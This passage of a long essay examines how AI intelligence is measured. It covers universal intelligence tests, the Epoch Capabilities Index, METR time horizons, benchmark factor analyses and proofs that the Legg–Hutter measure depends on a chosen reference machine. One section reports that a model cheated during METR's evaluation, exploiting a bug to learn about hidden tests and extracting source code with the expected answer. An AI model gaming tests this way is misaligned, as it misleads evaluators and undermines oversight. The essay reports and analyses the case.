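| Mean reward | 0.259 | 0.237 |
| Standard deviation | 0.122 | 0.150 |
| Correlation of reward with complexity | −0.444 | −0.257 |

Q-learning's small lead is easily explained by chance. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues used a repeated-measures analysis of variance, which compares the difference between the groups with the variation within them, and got a p-value of 0.506. If people and Q-learning were equally good, a gap at least this large would turn up about half the time. They also found no significant effect of the number of cells. The people showed no clear advantage over a program that the researchers themselves did not consider very intelligent, although a trial with only twenty people could miss a moderate difference in either direction.

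Insa-Cabrera and colleagues blamed the tests, which they said were probably not general enough. They wrote that "the results are not representing the real difference in intelligence" between humans and Q-learning. They also concluded that a test may work for humans and for machines but still be useless for placing both on one scale.

### Judging a test by who ought to win

*Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales*, Insa Cabrera's 2011 master's thesis on the same trial, was partly meant to check whether the scores matched the difference in intelligence that the researchers already expected. They didn't match, so he concluded that the test fails in its current state. He takes it for granted, without a test, that humans are far superior to Q-learning.

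This reasoning is circular if the purpose of the test is to find out who is more intelligent. The researchers learn nothing new from a result that agrees with their belief, and they reject the test if the result disagrees. IQ tests were rejected for the same reason when the 2003 program did well on them. Legg and Veness had also checked their test against a ranking they expected.

Researchers could reasonably check an intelligence test on obvious cases and then use it to settle doubtful ones. Someone who has just built a thermometer will check that it reads higher in boiling water than in ice, and will throw it away if it doesn't. Nobody thinks this is circular, because the thermometer's real use is on bowls of water that feel much the same. Comparing humans with Q-learning looks like an obvious case, because people use what they learned in one problem to solve the next, while this version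 of Q-learning started every exercise with an empty table.

But it's obvious only in the everyday sense of "intelligence", which covers language, knowledge and a lifetime of experience. Legg and Hutter instead defined intelligence as the ability to collect rewards across mostly simple and unfamiliar environments. The trial may have measured roughly that ability and confirmed their doubts about how far ahead people would be. If so, a better-designed test of the same definition would give the same result.

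The thermometer comparison is also limited because obvious cases can expose a bad test, but parity between humans and machines is not obvious, and Hernández-Orallo and Dowe said a test would be necessary to judge it. Suppose they revised the test until people comfortably beat Q-learning, and years later a machine matched people on it. Sceptics could then argue, as the researchers did in 2003 and 2011, that such a result only shows the test is faulty. To answer them, the researchers would need evidence for the test that doesn't depend on whether people or machines score higher.

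The trial supplied a little of this evidence. The theory predicts that rewards will fall as environments become more complex. This prediction could have failed, but it held for both groups, though complexity accounts for only about 20 per cent of the variation in Q-learning's rewards and 7 per cent in people's. Among exercises of the same size, the correlation was significant at all seven sizes for Q-learning but at only two for people. Even a strong correlation would show only that the researchers had a good scale of difficulty, and a task can have one without testing intelligence, as weightlifting does. Insa Cabrera says the tests measure "something" related to intelligence, but nobody can be sure that it is intelligence.

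A test with good construct validity, meaning that it measures what it is supposed to measure, should also predict how well an agent does outside the test. Neither the thesis nor the paper includes a check of this, such as whether people who did well on the grid also learned new games or unfamiliar software faster. Such a check would at least have shown whether the scores were meaningful within one species.

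### Why the people did no better

Some of the explanations are mundane. In a questionnaire afterwards, most participants said they hadn't understood how the exercises worked until about halfway through, when the patterns were getting long. They also found the coloured cells distracting. Good and Evil repeated fixed moves and never reacted to anybody. The researchers estimated complexity crudely, by compressing the sequence of moves with an ordinary file-compression program.

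The exercises may also have been too short for anyone to learn much. Both groups averaged around 0.25, while in the eight-cell example the follower, which learns nothing, got nearly 0.5. The environments were different, so the comparison is rough. But if neither group had time to work out the pattern, their scores would be close even if their abilities were very different. More moves might help people, but Insa-Cabrera and colleagues warn that they might help Q-learning more, since it learns slowly and people found the long patterns very hard to memorise.

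They thought the main problem was the choice of environments. A test that favours short programs will nearly always produce simple worlds with simple patterns. Insa Cabrera thinks three abilities made humans so successful: recognising what a new problem has in common with old ones, finding a workable strategy after a few attempts, and cooperating with others. Random short programs give little scope for the first and almost no scope for cooperation, because a program generated by chance would practically never contain other intelligent beings.

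Insa Cabrera also wants the test to adapt faster to the ability of whoever is taking it. He imagines testing donkeys and people in mazes, starting with one wall and adding one at a time. The test soon reaches a donkey's level, but people have to solve many easy mazes before they reach a difficult one. He also points out that two agents can both score 0.47 when one's score has settled there and the other's is still fluctuating, so a score should come with a measure of its stability.

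### Environments with other agents in them

The proposed repair is the Darwin–Wallace distribution, named after the two naturalists who discovered natural selection. Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and colleagues introduced it in *On more realistic environment distributions for defining, evaluating and developing intelligence* (2011), published in the same year as the trial. Other minds are extremely rare in random programs, but animals have spent millions of years evolving among other creatures, competing and sometimes cooperating with them. A test of intelligence should therefore favour environments that contain other agents.

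Evolving agents to fill a test would take too long, so in the practical version Insa Cabrera describes, researchers would first test many programs alone and then put them into new environments as rivals or partners. Because the programs vary in ability, the environments would range from easy to very hard. In their 2010 paper, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe had already suggested adding agents about as intelligent as the examinee.

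The thesis includes a small experiment of this kind. When Insa Cabrera put the random program, the follower, the oracle and Q-learning into the same environments together, the follower and the oracle did as well as before, but Q-learning did worse. The positions of the extra agents made its table much larger and gave it no useful information. So other agents can lower Q-learning's score, which is what the researchers needed. But to show that the new environments test social intelligence, they would need an agent that does better because it understands what the others are doing.

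The shortcut also makes an agent's score depend on which other agents are in the environment, a problem that the universal measure was supposed to remove. If the programs in the pool improved, the same agent would score lower without having changed. The first generation of the pool would also get its ratings from the solitary test, which the researchers had just found inadequate.

The circularity also remains. In the study by Herrmann, Call and colleagues, children outdid chimpanzees only on social tasks, so a test with more social environments will probably put humans further ahead. The evolutionary argument gives a reason to include such environments regardless of who does better in them, but it doesn't determine how many to include. If the researchers keep adding them until humans beat Q-learning by the expected margin, they are still using humans as the yardstick.

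## The case for gauging progress without defining intelligence

Most people who track AI progress today work without a definition of intelligence. They collect scores from existing tests, look for a number that summarises them, and judge it by its usefulness. Their best precedent is the thermometer, which doctors and brewers used for more than a century although its makers could not have said exactly what it measured. Daniel Fahrenheit was making reliable mercury thermometers in the early eighteenth century, but William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, did not propose a temperature scale based on the theory of heat until 1848.

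Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013) make this comparison with thermometers in *On the universality of cognitive tests*, partly as a complaint. People once designed thermometers without knowing the exact definition of what they were measuring. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo object that most existing tests of humans, animals and machines are designed in much the same way, without starting from a formal notion of intelligence. Testers judge a question's difficulty by how some population performs on it, and the ability being tested ends up defined as whatever the test measures.

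People still came to trust early thermometers because two good ones gave similar readings in the same bath, and the readings predicted things anyone could check, such as whether water would freeze. A score for AI could earn trust in the same way, by agreeing with other scores and predicting results not used to calculate it.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Attempts to gauge progress usually start with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that many AI models attempt. Any one benchmark works only over a limited range of ability. According to *A benchmark is a sensor*, questions of similar difficulty make a benchmark sensitive within a narrow band, while questions of very different difficulty cover a wide range but leave few at each level, so the results are noisy.

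Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get round this by stitching many benchmarks together. They assume that each model has a single capability, C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The model's expected score on the benchmark is then

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. Ho and colleagues put GPT-4's capability at 1.60 and GPT-5's at 2.65. On three imaginary benchmarks, each with a slope of 2, the formula gives these scores:

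| Benchmark | Difficulty | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.5 | 90% | 99% | 9 points |
| Middling | 2.0 | 31% | 79% | 48 points |
| Hard | 3.0 | 6% | 33% | 27 points |

The difference in capability is the same in every row, but someone who saw only the easy benchmark would think that little had changed.

In practice, researchers estimate capabilities from scores. Suppose one model took only the easy and middling benchmarks and another took only the middling and hard ones. The two can be compared through the benchmarks they share, and with enough such overlaps a computer can estimate every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty at once. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They gave the computer no information about release dates or computing power, yet the estimated capability of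 the best models rose in a roughly straight line over time.

Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version of this scale as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which correlated with Hernández-Orallo's new C-test. The index rescales the scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150, much as the Celsius scale uses the freezing and boiling points of water. If the lower anchor is the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Ho and colleagues put at 1.81, then GPT-4 scores about 125. According to Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, the highest published score is 166, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has 164 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol has 162.

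The frontier rose by about 25 points in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and by 16 in the 13 months between GPT-5 and Astra. In December 2025, Ho and colleagues estimated that the frontier was gaining 0.55 units a year, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.45 to 0.67. On the published scale, that is about 14 points in 13 months, with an interval of roughly 12 to 17, so the 16-point gain fell within it. This is only a rough test of prediction, because Epoch AI now uses 41 benchmarks and has also changed its statistical method, but the estimate was fairly accurate even though the measure has no theory behind it.

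### Whether "progress sped up" means anything on this scale

Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the slopes. The index's zero and unit are therefore arbitrary, so it is an interval scale at best. Such a scale can support claims about acceleration, but not the claim that Astra is 11 per cent more capable than GPT-5.

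Ho and colleagues found that frontier progress sped up in April 2024, from 0.352 units a year to 0.689, or 1.95 times as fast. Shifting or stretching the scale does not change that ratio.

It does not survive bending the scale, and the data permit bending. Replace every capability C with X = e^C and every difficulty D with Y = e^D. The formula becomes

score = X^α / (X^α + Y^α)

and it predicts exactly the same scores as before. GPT-4 is now at about 5 and GPT-5 at about 14. A frontier that gained a steady 0.55 units a year on the old scale grows by 73 per cent a year on the new one, so every year's gain is bigger than the last. No benchmark result could show which scale is the right one. Ho and colleagues chose their version because it was simple.

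The sudden change of pace in April 2024, however, appears on both scales. On the bent scale, growth jumps from 42 to 99 per cent a year. Researchers can reasonably say that something changed that spring, but whether AI was speeding up before and after the break depends on the scale they choose.

The break itself could be noise. When Ho and colleagues ran their method on simulated data that contained no acceleration, it wrongly detected one 38 per cent of the time on average. They recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for closer study.

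Newer claims of acceleration rely on the companies' internal data. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's. It found that Anthropic's version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and that the earlier pace may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The difference is smaller for OpenAI's internal version, which has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 points a year since late 2024 for Epoch AI's, according to the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских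 задач* (2026).

### Measuring AI in hours of human work

An index value means little to anyone who doesn't already know the models. METR's time horizon uses a more familiar unit, time. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software. It then has an AI model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 per cent. A model that succeeds on 90 per cent of ten-minute tasks, 50 per cent of one-hour tasks and 10 per cent of six-hour tasks has a 50 per cent time horizon of one hour.

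The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that GPT-3.5 managed tasks of about 30 seconds and GPT-4 tasks of about four minutes. OpenAI's o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024, GPT-5 three hours in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 twelve hours in February 2026.

The time horizon and the index agree well. Ho and colleagues found that their capability estimates accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. People trust thermometers because of similar agreement, but it would be more convincing here if the two measures used very different tasks. Both rely heavily on work that a computer can mark, so they could share a bias.

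Time horizons are measured in hours, which are a ratio scale, but the hours are how long tasks take people. Doubling a model's time horizon therefore need not double its ability, and successive doublings need not be equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for AI hardly changed across tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes, and rose almost evenly outside that range. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from three minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

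METR's time horizons support claims about the pace of change better than claims that a particular model can do twelve hours of work. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exact. The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. But counting people's failed attempts raised the time horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, and a systematic error as large as the differences between the human testers could more than double or halve them.

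Critics mostly object to what the number seems to imply. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus points out that it covers software tasks, not general intelligence, and that succeeding half the time is a low bar. METR also publishes time horizons for an 80 per cent success rate, which are much shorter. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a 99 per cent version would need many more tasks, all of them very short, and that a few faulty tasks could distort it. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that the human testers were a small, biased sample.

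In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares the time horizon with records of real work. He estimates that AI can handle tasks of about nine minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI with 80 per cent success, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards. Estimates that convert the index into a time horizon are 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI. Part of the gap arises because METR's testers were skilled but new to each task, and a specialist can be up to ten times faster. That leaves a factor of three or four, which Naam attributes to how messy real work is. The time horizon may still rise and fall with real ability, but its hours don't correspond to hours of ordinary office work.

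### Where the time horizon runs out

To measure a model, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. By January 2026 its collection had few tasks that the newest models couldn't do, as METR (2026) acknowledged when it released an enlarged version. The 95 per cent interval around the twelve-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from five to 66 hours.

In its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same setup. For example, the model exploited a bug to learn about a task's hidden tests and extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The model's time horizon depended on how METR scored those attempts.

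| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The upper limit in the middle row is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three numbers robust. It concluded that the model was probably not far ahead of its rivals, based partly on other benchmark scores and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That may well be right, but because METR used the trend to interpret the result, the result can't also be evidence for the trend.

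A definition would have helped here. Under Legg and Hutter's definition, which counts only rewards, a model that finds a hidden answer has done well. METR wanted to know whether the model could do the work, so by default it counts the same behaviour as failure. The choice of how to count it changed the result more than twentyfold, and METR could not have made that choice by collecting more data.

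In November 2026, METR raised the ceiling on the task lengths it can measure by including much longer tasks in a new collection, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

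The update also includes tasks that call for judgement, and models did badly on them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks are the closest thing to an independent check on the time horizon, and their results disagree with it. The time horizon may be tracking progress on work that a computer can mark, while other kinds of work lag some way behind.

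### Does one factor underlie the scores?

A single index makes sense only if models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Psychologists found this pattern in people more than a century ago, and they use factor analysis to look for a hidden quantity that would explain why scores rise and fall together. If two tests each correlate 0.9 with the hidden quantity and share nothing else, they correlate 0.81 with each other, and the quantity accounts for 81 per cent of the variation in each.

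Language models show the pattern strongly. In a 2023 preprint, David Ilić analysed 1,232 models from a public leaderboard and 88 from an older one, and reported that a single general factor accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in scores. Among people, the general factor usually accounts for roughly half or less. In 2024, Ilić and Gilles Gignac studied 591 models on 12 tests and again found positive correlations throughout and a general factor, along with a narrower factor for knowledge, reading and writing. They left open whether the general factor reflects intelligence or only achievement, meaning what the models had learned from their training data.

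Other analyses found more than one factor. In 2023, Ryan Burnell and colleagues analysed the results of 29 models on 27 tasks and found that three factors (reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling) described them better than one. In 2025, Greg Burnham analysed essentially the same data as Ho and colleagues, who cite his work, and found that two components explain most of the variation. One is roughly the capability that the index measures. He named the other "Claudiness" because it describes models that are strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics, as Anthropic's Claude models often were.

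Neglecting the smaller factor can change which model ranks first. Astra holds the record on Epoch AI's mathematics index with 170, but on the software engineering index it scores 164 and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167. A single number still works for comparing models from 2023 with those from 2026, because the gap between generations is far larger than these differences, but it works much less well for ranking this year's leading models.

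### Profiles of abilities

Some researchers would rather report several numbers than one. In 2025, Lexin Zhou, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed 18 general scales, covering abilities such as reasoning, kinds of knowledge and metacognition (judging what one knows). A language model uses each scale's written rubric to rate how much of that ability a question demands. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds about half the time. This resembles Epoch AI's method, except that a question's difficulty depends on its content rather than on other models' results, so it doesn't change when new or stronger models are tested.

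Zhou and colleagues applied the scales to 15 language models and 63 tasks. The ratings were better than the alternatives they tried at predicting which questions a model would get right, especially on tasks and benchmarks that were new to the predictor. They also showed that benchmarks often measure something other than their stated subject. For example, a benchmark drawn from civil service examinations and meant to test logical reasoning also requires specialised knowledge and metacognition, which neither the index nor the time horizon would reveal.

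*A Definition of AGI*, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2025, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes its list of ten equally weighted areas, including mathematics, visual processing and speed, from the psychology of human intelligence. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent in total and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent. GPT-5 earned full marks in mathematics but none in storing long-term memories, an unevenness that the total does not show.

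The equal weights are a choice, even though the percentages look like a ratio scale. Doubling the weight of long-term memory storage and reducing the others proportionally would lower GPT-5's total to about 52. The scale also stops at 100 and uses an educated human as its benchmark, so it is better suited to measuring how close AI has come to people than to comparing systems that surpass them or systems of a very different kind.

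### The reply from those who want a theory

Researchers who want a definition first can accept all these results and still deny that they measure intelligence. A common factor describes only the systems and tasks analyzed. Among schoolchildren of all ages, height and vocabulary rise together, so factor analysis will find a general factor behind them. That factor is age, and it nearly disappears among ten-year-olds. Language models differ widely in size and training, and Ho and colleagues found that capability grows roughly with the logarithm of the computing power used in training. The general factor in AI may therefore largely measure how much training a model has had. Leaderboards also contain many variants of the same few models, so a sample of 591 models contains far fewer independent cases.

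The choice of tasks matters as much. Ho and colleagues concede that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would in effect double its weight in the index without adding information, and that their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. If companies had published more benchmarks of tact or manual skill, the common factor might look different.

A pragmatist can answer that nobody needs the true factor to see that GPT-6 Astra is far ahead of GPT-4. The two do much the same kind of work, and almost any reasonable mixture of tasks would put them in the same order. If the mixture goes out of date, Epoch AI can add benchmarks and recalculate. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo warned in 2013 that tests revised in this way may suit one population or one stage of technology, and then need revising again whenever the population grows or the technology improves. Mercury thermometers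 had a similar weakness because mercury freezes at about −39 °C. Measuring colder temperatures required other instruments and eventually a theory that connected them.

Comparing people with language models already raises this problem for the index. For years, models answered graduate-level science questions that most adults could only guess at, while failing visual puzzles that most adults found easy. In the formula behind the index, a higher score on any benchmark with a positive slope means a higher capability, so the science questions would rank the models above most adults and the puzzles would rank them below. No single value of C for an ordinary adult can reproduce both results. An index that tracks progress across successive language models may therefore still be unable to place people on the same scale.

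## The case that no single objective scale exists

Legg and Hutter's measure can rank agents only after someone chooses a reference machine, the computer used to count program lengths, and a different choice can reverse the ranking. In the earlier example, three environments had complexities of 2, 4 and 7 bits, and Agent B beat Agent A by 0.256 to 0.070. Suppose both agents behave as before, but a second reference machine has a short program for the third environment and only a long one for the first, so the complexities become 7, 4 and 2 bits.

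| Environment | New complexity | New weight | A's reward | B's reward | Added to A's score | Added to B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7 bits | 0.0078 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.0016 | 0.0070 |
| Second | 4 bits | 0.0625 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.0125 | 0.0313 |
| Third | 2 bits | 0.2500 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.2500 | 0 |
| Total | | | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.264 | 0.038 |

A now scores almost seven times as high as B. Both machines are universal, and nothing in the formula favours either of them.

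### Why the invariance theorem doesn't protect the ranking

The invariance theorem guarantees only that complexities change by at most a fixed number of bits. In the example the largest change is 5 bits, which can multiply or divide a weight by 32 because complexity is in the exponent of the weight. To be sure of staying ahead after any such change, B would have needed 32 × 32 = 1,024 times A's score, but its lead was less than fourfold. Translating between two real computers usually takes far more than 5 bits, and 100 bits could change a weight by a factor of more than 10³⁰.

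The theorem is much more useful for prediction than for action. When Solomonoff's method predicts a computable sequence of bits, the sequence's complexity limits the number of errors, and using a different machine raises that limit by at most a fixed number. A thousand extra errors hardly matter in a billion predictions, and the next bit arrives whether or not the last guess was right. But an agent that acts can cut itself off from most of the environment with one bad choice, and it may never learn what the other choices would have brought. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) concludes that there can be no invariance theorem for AIXI, the theoretical agent that scores highest on Legg and Hutter's scale.

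### One environment can decide the score

Bill Hibbard had already shown how far the choice of machine can distort the measure, in *Bias and No Free Lunch in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2009). The details are in a longer version, *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2008). For any reference machine and any environment, such as chess, one can build a new machine that runs chess when its program is the single bit 1. If a program begins with eleven zeros, the new machine drops them and runs the rest on the old machine. It never finishes running any other program.

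The new machine is still universal, because it can do everything the old one could using programs eleven bits longer. But chess now has a weight of 1/2, and all other environments together have at most 1/2,048, so an agent's intelligence is half its chess score plus a tiny remainder. Legg and Hutter had ranked the chess computer Deep Blue below a basic learning program, but on this machine Deep Blue would be near the top of the scale. One could just as easily build a machine that favours noughts and crosses.

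### With equal weights, the agents tie

Hibbard also considered the case where all environments count equally. His environments are finite-state machines, which have a fixed number of states. The current state and the agent's action determine the reward, the observation and the next state. He gave every machine of the same size the same weight and allowed only machines that never return to a state they have left. In that case, every agent earns exactly the average of the possible rewards.

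Suppose the only rewards are 0 and 1. Each time the agent acts, it is in a state it has never been in before. For every environment that gives a reward of 1 for its action in that state, there is another that gives 0 and is otherwise identical. The agent's experience so far is the same in both, so it can't tell which one it is in. Averaged over such pairs, the reward is 1/2 whether the agent is brilliant or acts at random.

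The ban on returning to old states is essential. If each of two buttons either always gives a reward of 1 or always gives 0, there are four possible environments. With equal weights, an agent that always presses the left button averages 0.5 per round. An agent that switches buttons after a zero also averages 0.5 in the first round, but 0.75 in the second. Learning helps here because the situation repeats.

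Hibbard defends the ban on physical grounds. Irreversible processes are presumably always going on somewhere, so the universe never returns to exactly the same state. People still learn because new situations resemble old ones, and similar situations usually have similar results. Equal weighting removes that tendency, so in Hibbard's model any difference between agents must come from the weights.

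Supporters of the measure reply that some weights are better than others. In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) argue for a universal bias towards simplicity, which would allow an algorithm to succeed in every interesting kind of problem. If they are right, we have good reason to give simple environments more weight. But how simple an environment is still depends on the machine used to describe it.

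Hibbard's remedy is to write environments in an ordinary programming language that includes arithmetic, and to set upper and lower limits on program length. Many of the environments would then respond smoothly to an agent's actions, as the physical world often does. He thinks a useful measure depends on how well the weights it gives to environments represent that world in abstract form. That is a sensible aim, but it departs from Legg and Hutter's, which was to rely on the mathematics of computation alone.

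### What Leike and Hutter proved

Marcus Hutter co-developed the measure and co-wrote the strongest results against its objectivity. The 2015 proofs assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that later rewards are discounted to keep the total finite, that the agent has finitely many possible actions and perceptions, and that every environment in a broad computable class has positive weight. They don't assume that the reference machine is a natural one. In 2007, Legg and Hutter made slightly different assumptions, using a narrower class of environments and no explicit discounting.

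The simplest proof uses a measure designed to give AIXI a low score. In one environment, an agent never receives any reward if its first move is the one AIXI would make, and receives a constant reward of 1 after any other first move. This environment gets 99.9 per cent of the weight, and all the others share the rest. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999.

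Another proof keeps the measure fixed and changes the machine that AIXI uses to judge which environments are probable. For any policy that a computer can follow, the proof adds an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but never gives any reward again once the agent deviates. Leike and Hutter call the resulting starting beliefs a "dogmatic prior". In one version, AIXI initially assigns this environment a probability of about 99 per cent. Deviating then has an expected reward of at most 0.01, so AIXI follows the policy as long as the expected reward for doing so is higher than that.

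AIXI can't correct this belief through experience, because as long as it obeys, the threatening environment produces exactly the same observations as normal environments. Suppose its task is to predict bits, with a reward of 1 for each correct answer. AIXI could stick forever to a policy that gets one bit in three right, although tossing a coin would get half of them right.

Leike and Hutter also describe a machine on which all agents get the same score if only a fixed number of rounds counts. In the version with two possible actions, every program starts with one extra bit for each round, and the machine uses that bit to decide whether to swap the actions. Because the bits amount to coin tosses, the environment receives random actions whatever the agent does. Hibbard had written in 2008 that it would be interesting to find a machine on which all agents scored almost the same.

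Because of these results, Leike and Hutter call Legg–Hutter intelligence "entirely subjective", meaning that it depends on a choice of machine that the theory leaves open. They also call the theory "relative", which seems more exact, because once the machine is fixed, an agent's score is a mathematical fact that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

The proofs also show little about how often two ordinary computers would disagree. Leike and Hutter call the machines they constructed unnatural, but a limit on the length of translation programs would not easily exclude them. A machine with a dogmatic prior at a setting of 0.001 needs just ten extra bits to imitate the normal machine. The normal machine can imitate it with a program about as long as the descriptions of the normal machine and the policy combined. That program can be short for a policy as simple as "do nothing", which scores close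 to the maximum on the resulting machine.

Legg and Veness partly defend AIXI. They expect it to score highly on any reference machine if agents can practise on sample environments before the test, as Legg and Hutter had suggested. AIXI would presumably discover a rigged first move during practice. Practice would help less against a dogmatic prior, since AIXI would probably obey the policy then too. Legg and Veness accept that the choice of machine matters for more limited agents, which include every agent anyone can build.

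### Bennett's objection to software minds

Bennett (2023) argues in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* that Leike and Hutter's result is a symptom of a wider mistake. He writes f₁ for a piece of software, f₂ for the interpreter that runs it and f₃ for the world in which it pursues its goals. The outcome is f₃(f₂(f₁)), so the software has no behaviour of its own. The same string of bits can be a chess program on one processor and gibberish on another. Descartes thought that an immaterial mind acts on the body through the pineal gland. Bennett argues that AI researchers who talk about intelligent software repeat this error, treating the software as the mind and the interpreter as the gland.

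This explains the dogmatic AIXI well, because the machine that AIXI uses to judge simplicity helps determine what it does. It doesn't explain the rigged measure, where AIXI behaves as before and only the weights of the environments change. A tester could meet Bennett's objection by testing software and hardware together, much as psychologists test whole people, but would still have to choose the weights.

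Bennett's alternative doesn't use program length. He treats mind, body and environment as parts of one system, which passes through a series of states, and he defines a task by its inputs and correct outputs. When several rules fit the examples seen so far, he prefers the "weakest", meaning the one that the most possible outcomes would satisfy. Suppose every correct answer so far has been an even number below 100, and "even" is enough to rule out every wrong answer. Both "even" and "even and below 100" fit, but "even" is weaker because more numbers satisfy it. On a computer with a one-symbol instruction for "even and below 100", that rule might be shorter, but "even" would still be weaker because the computer's instructions don't affect how many numbers satisfy each rule.

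Bennett uses this to derive an upper bound on intelligence, which he understands as the ability to generalise from few examples. He calls the set of facts about the world that a system can represent its vocabulary. A system reaches the bound if it picks the weakest correct rule and can express it in the best possible vocabulary. He regards the bound as objective, but no real system can reach it because real systems have finite vocabularies.

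However, his claim that weakness is the best guide also depends on choices, because it holds for a fixed vocabulary and assumes that all tasks are equally likely. He says any other assumption would imply that the environment favours some goals over others. But the list of tasks depends on the vocabulary. If a system's vocabulary has many words for colours and few for sounds, most of its tasks will concern colour, and treating them all as equally likely favours agents that are good with colours. The theoretical upper bound avoids this problem by allowing every possible distinction, but comparing two real systems requires choosing a vocabulary, which raises much the same difficulty as choosing a reference machine.

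### Looking for a natural machine

The most ambitious reply is that some reference machines are more natural than others, and only the more natural ones should count. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe rely on something like this when they say their approach measures general intelligence if examiners use "unbiased universal machines" to generate the environments. If mathematicians could identify those machines, most of Legg and Hutter's original claim would hold.

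Markus Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* starts with the string of results from a million coin tosses. On an ordinary simple computer, the probability that a random program produces that string is around 2^(−1,000,000). A second computer prints the string when its program starts with 0, and otherwise drops the first bit and behaves like the ordinary computer. On this one the probability is at least 1/2. The second computer seems contrived, but both are universal, and nothing in the theory of algorithmic probability favors the first.

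Müller noticed that the contrived computer needs only one extra bit to imitate the ordinary one, while the ordinary one needs about a million bits to imitate the contrived one. Perhaps unnatural computers are those that other computers need many bits to imitate. To test this idea, he imagined a random walk among all universal computers. At each step, the current computer receives a random bit and from then on behaves like some other computer, which becomes the next stop on the walk. If the walk settled into a stable pattern, the share of time it spent at each computer would measure how natural that computer was.

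The random walk between universal computers doesn't settle. Müller constructed an endless chain of these computers in which each imitates the next with a probability that quickly approaches 1 along the chain. A walk that enters the chain has at least a 28 per cent chance of following it for ever. He compares this to a computer virus, because each computer in the chain produces many slightly modified copies of itself.

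Müller concluded from a second argument that other methods would fail as well. A physicist describing the state of a gas as a string of bits could list the particles' positions first and then their velocities, or the other way round. Each format makes some states look simpler than they do in the other, and switching formats only renames the states. Similarly, renaming a computer's outputs by a fixed rule gives another computer whose relations of imitation match the original's exactly, so we can't use those relations to tell which naming is the natural one. Some restricted sets of computers give a stable pattern, and within such a set Müller can remove part of the dependence on the machine. But renaming the outputs of the whole set gives another set that is equally justified. Müller proved that his own method fails, but his conclusion that every other method must fail too is a well-supported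 interpretation.

A less ambitious rule might still be useful. Following a suggestion by Legg and Hutter, Hibbard (2014) mentions choosing the universal machine with the fewest states in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*. This would exclude most machines designed to produce a particular result, but someone would still have to choose which kind of machine to count states in, and a machine that is small in one design may be large in another.

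### Averaging over machines

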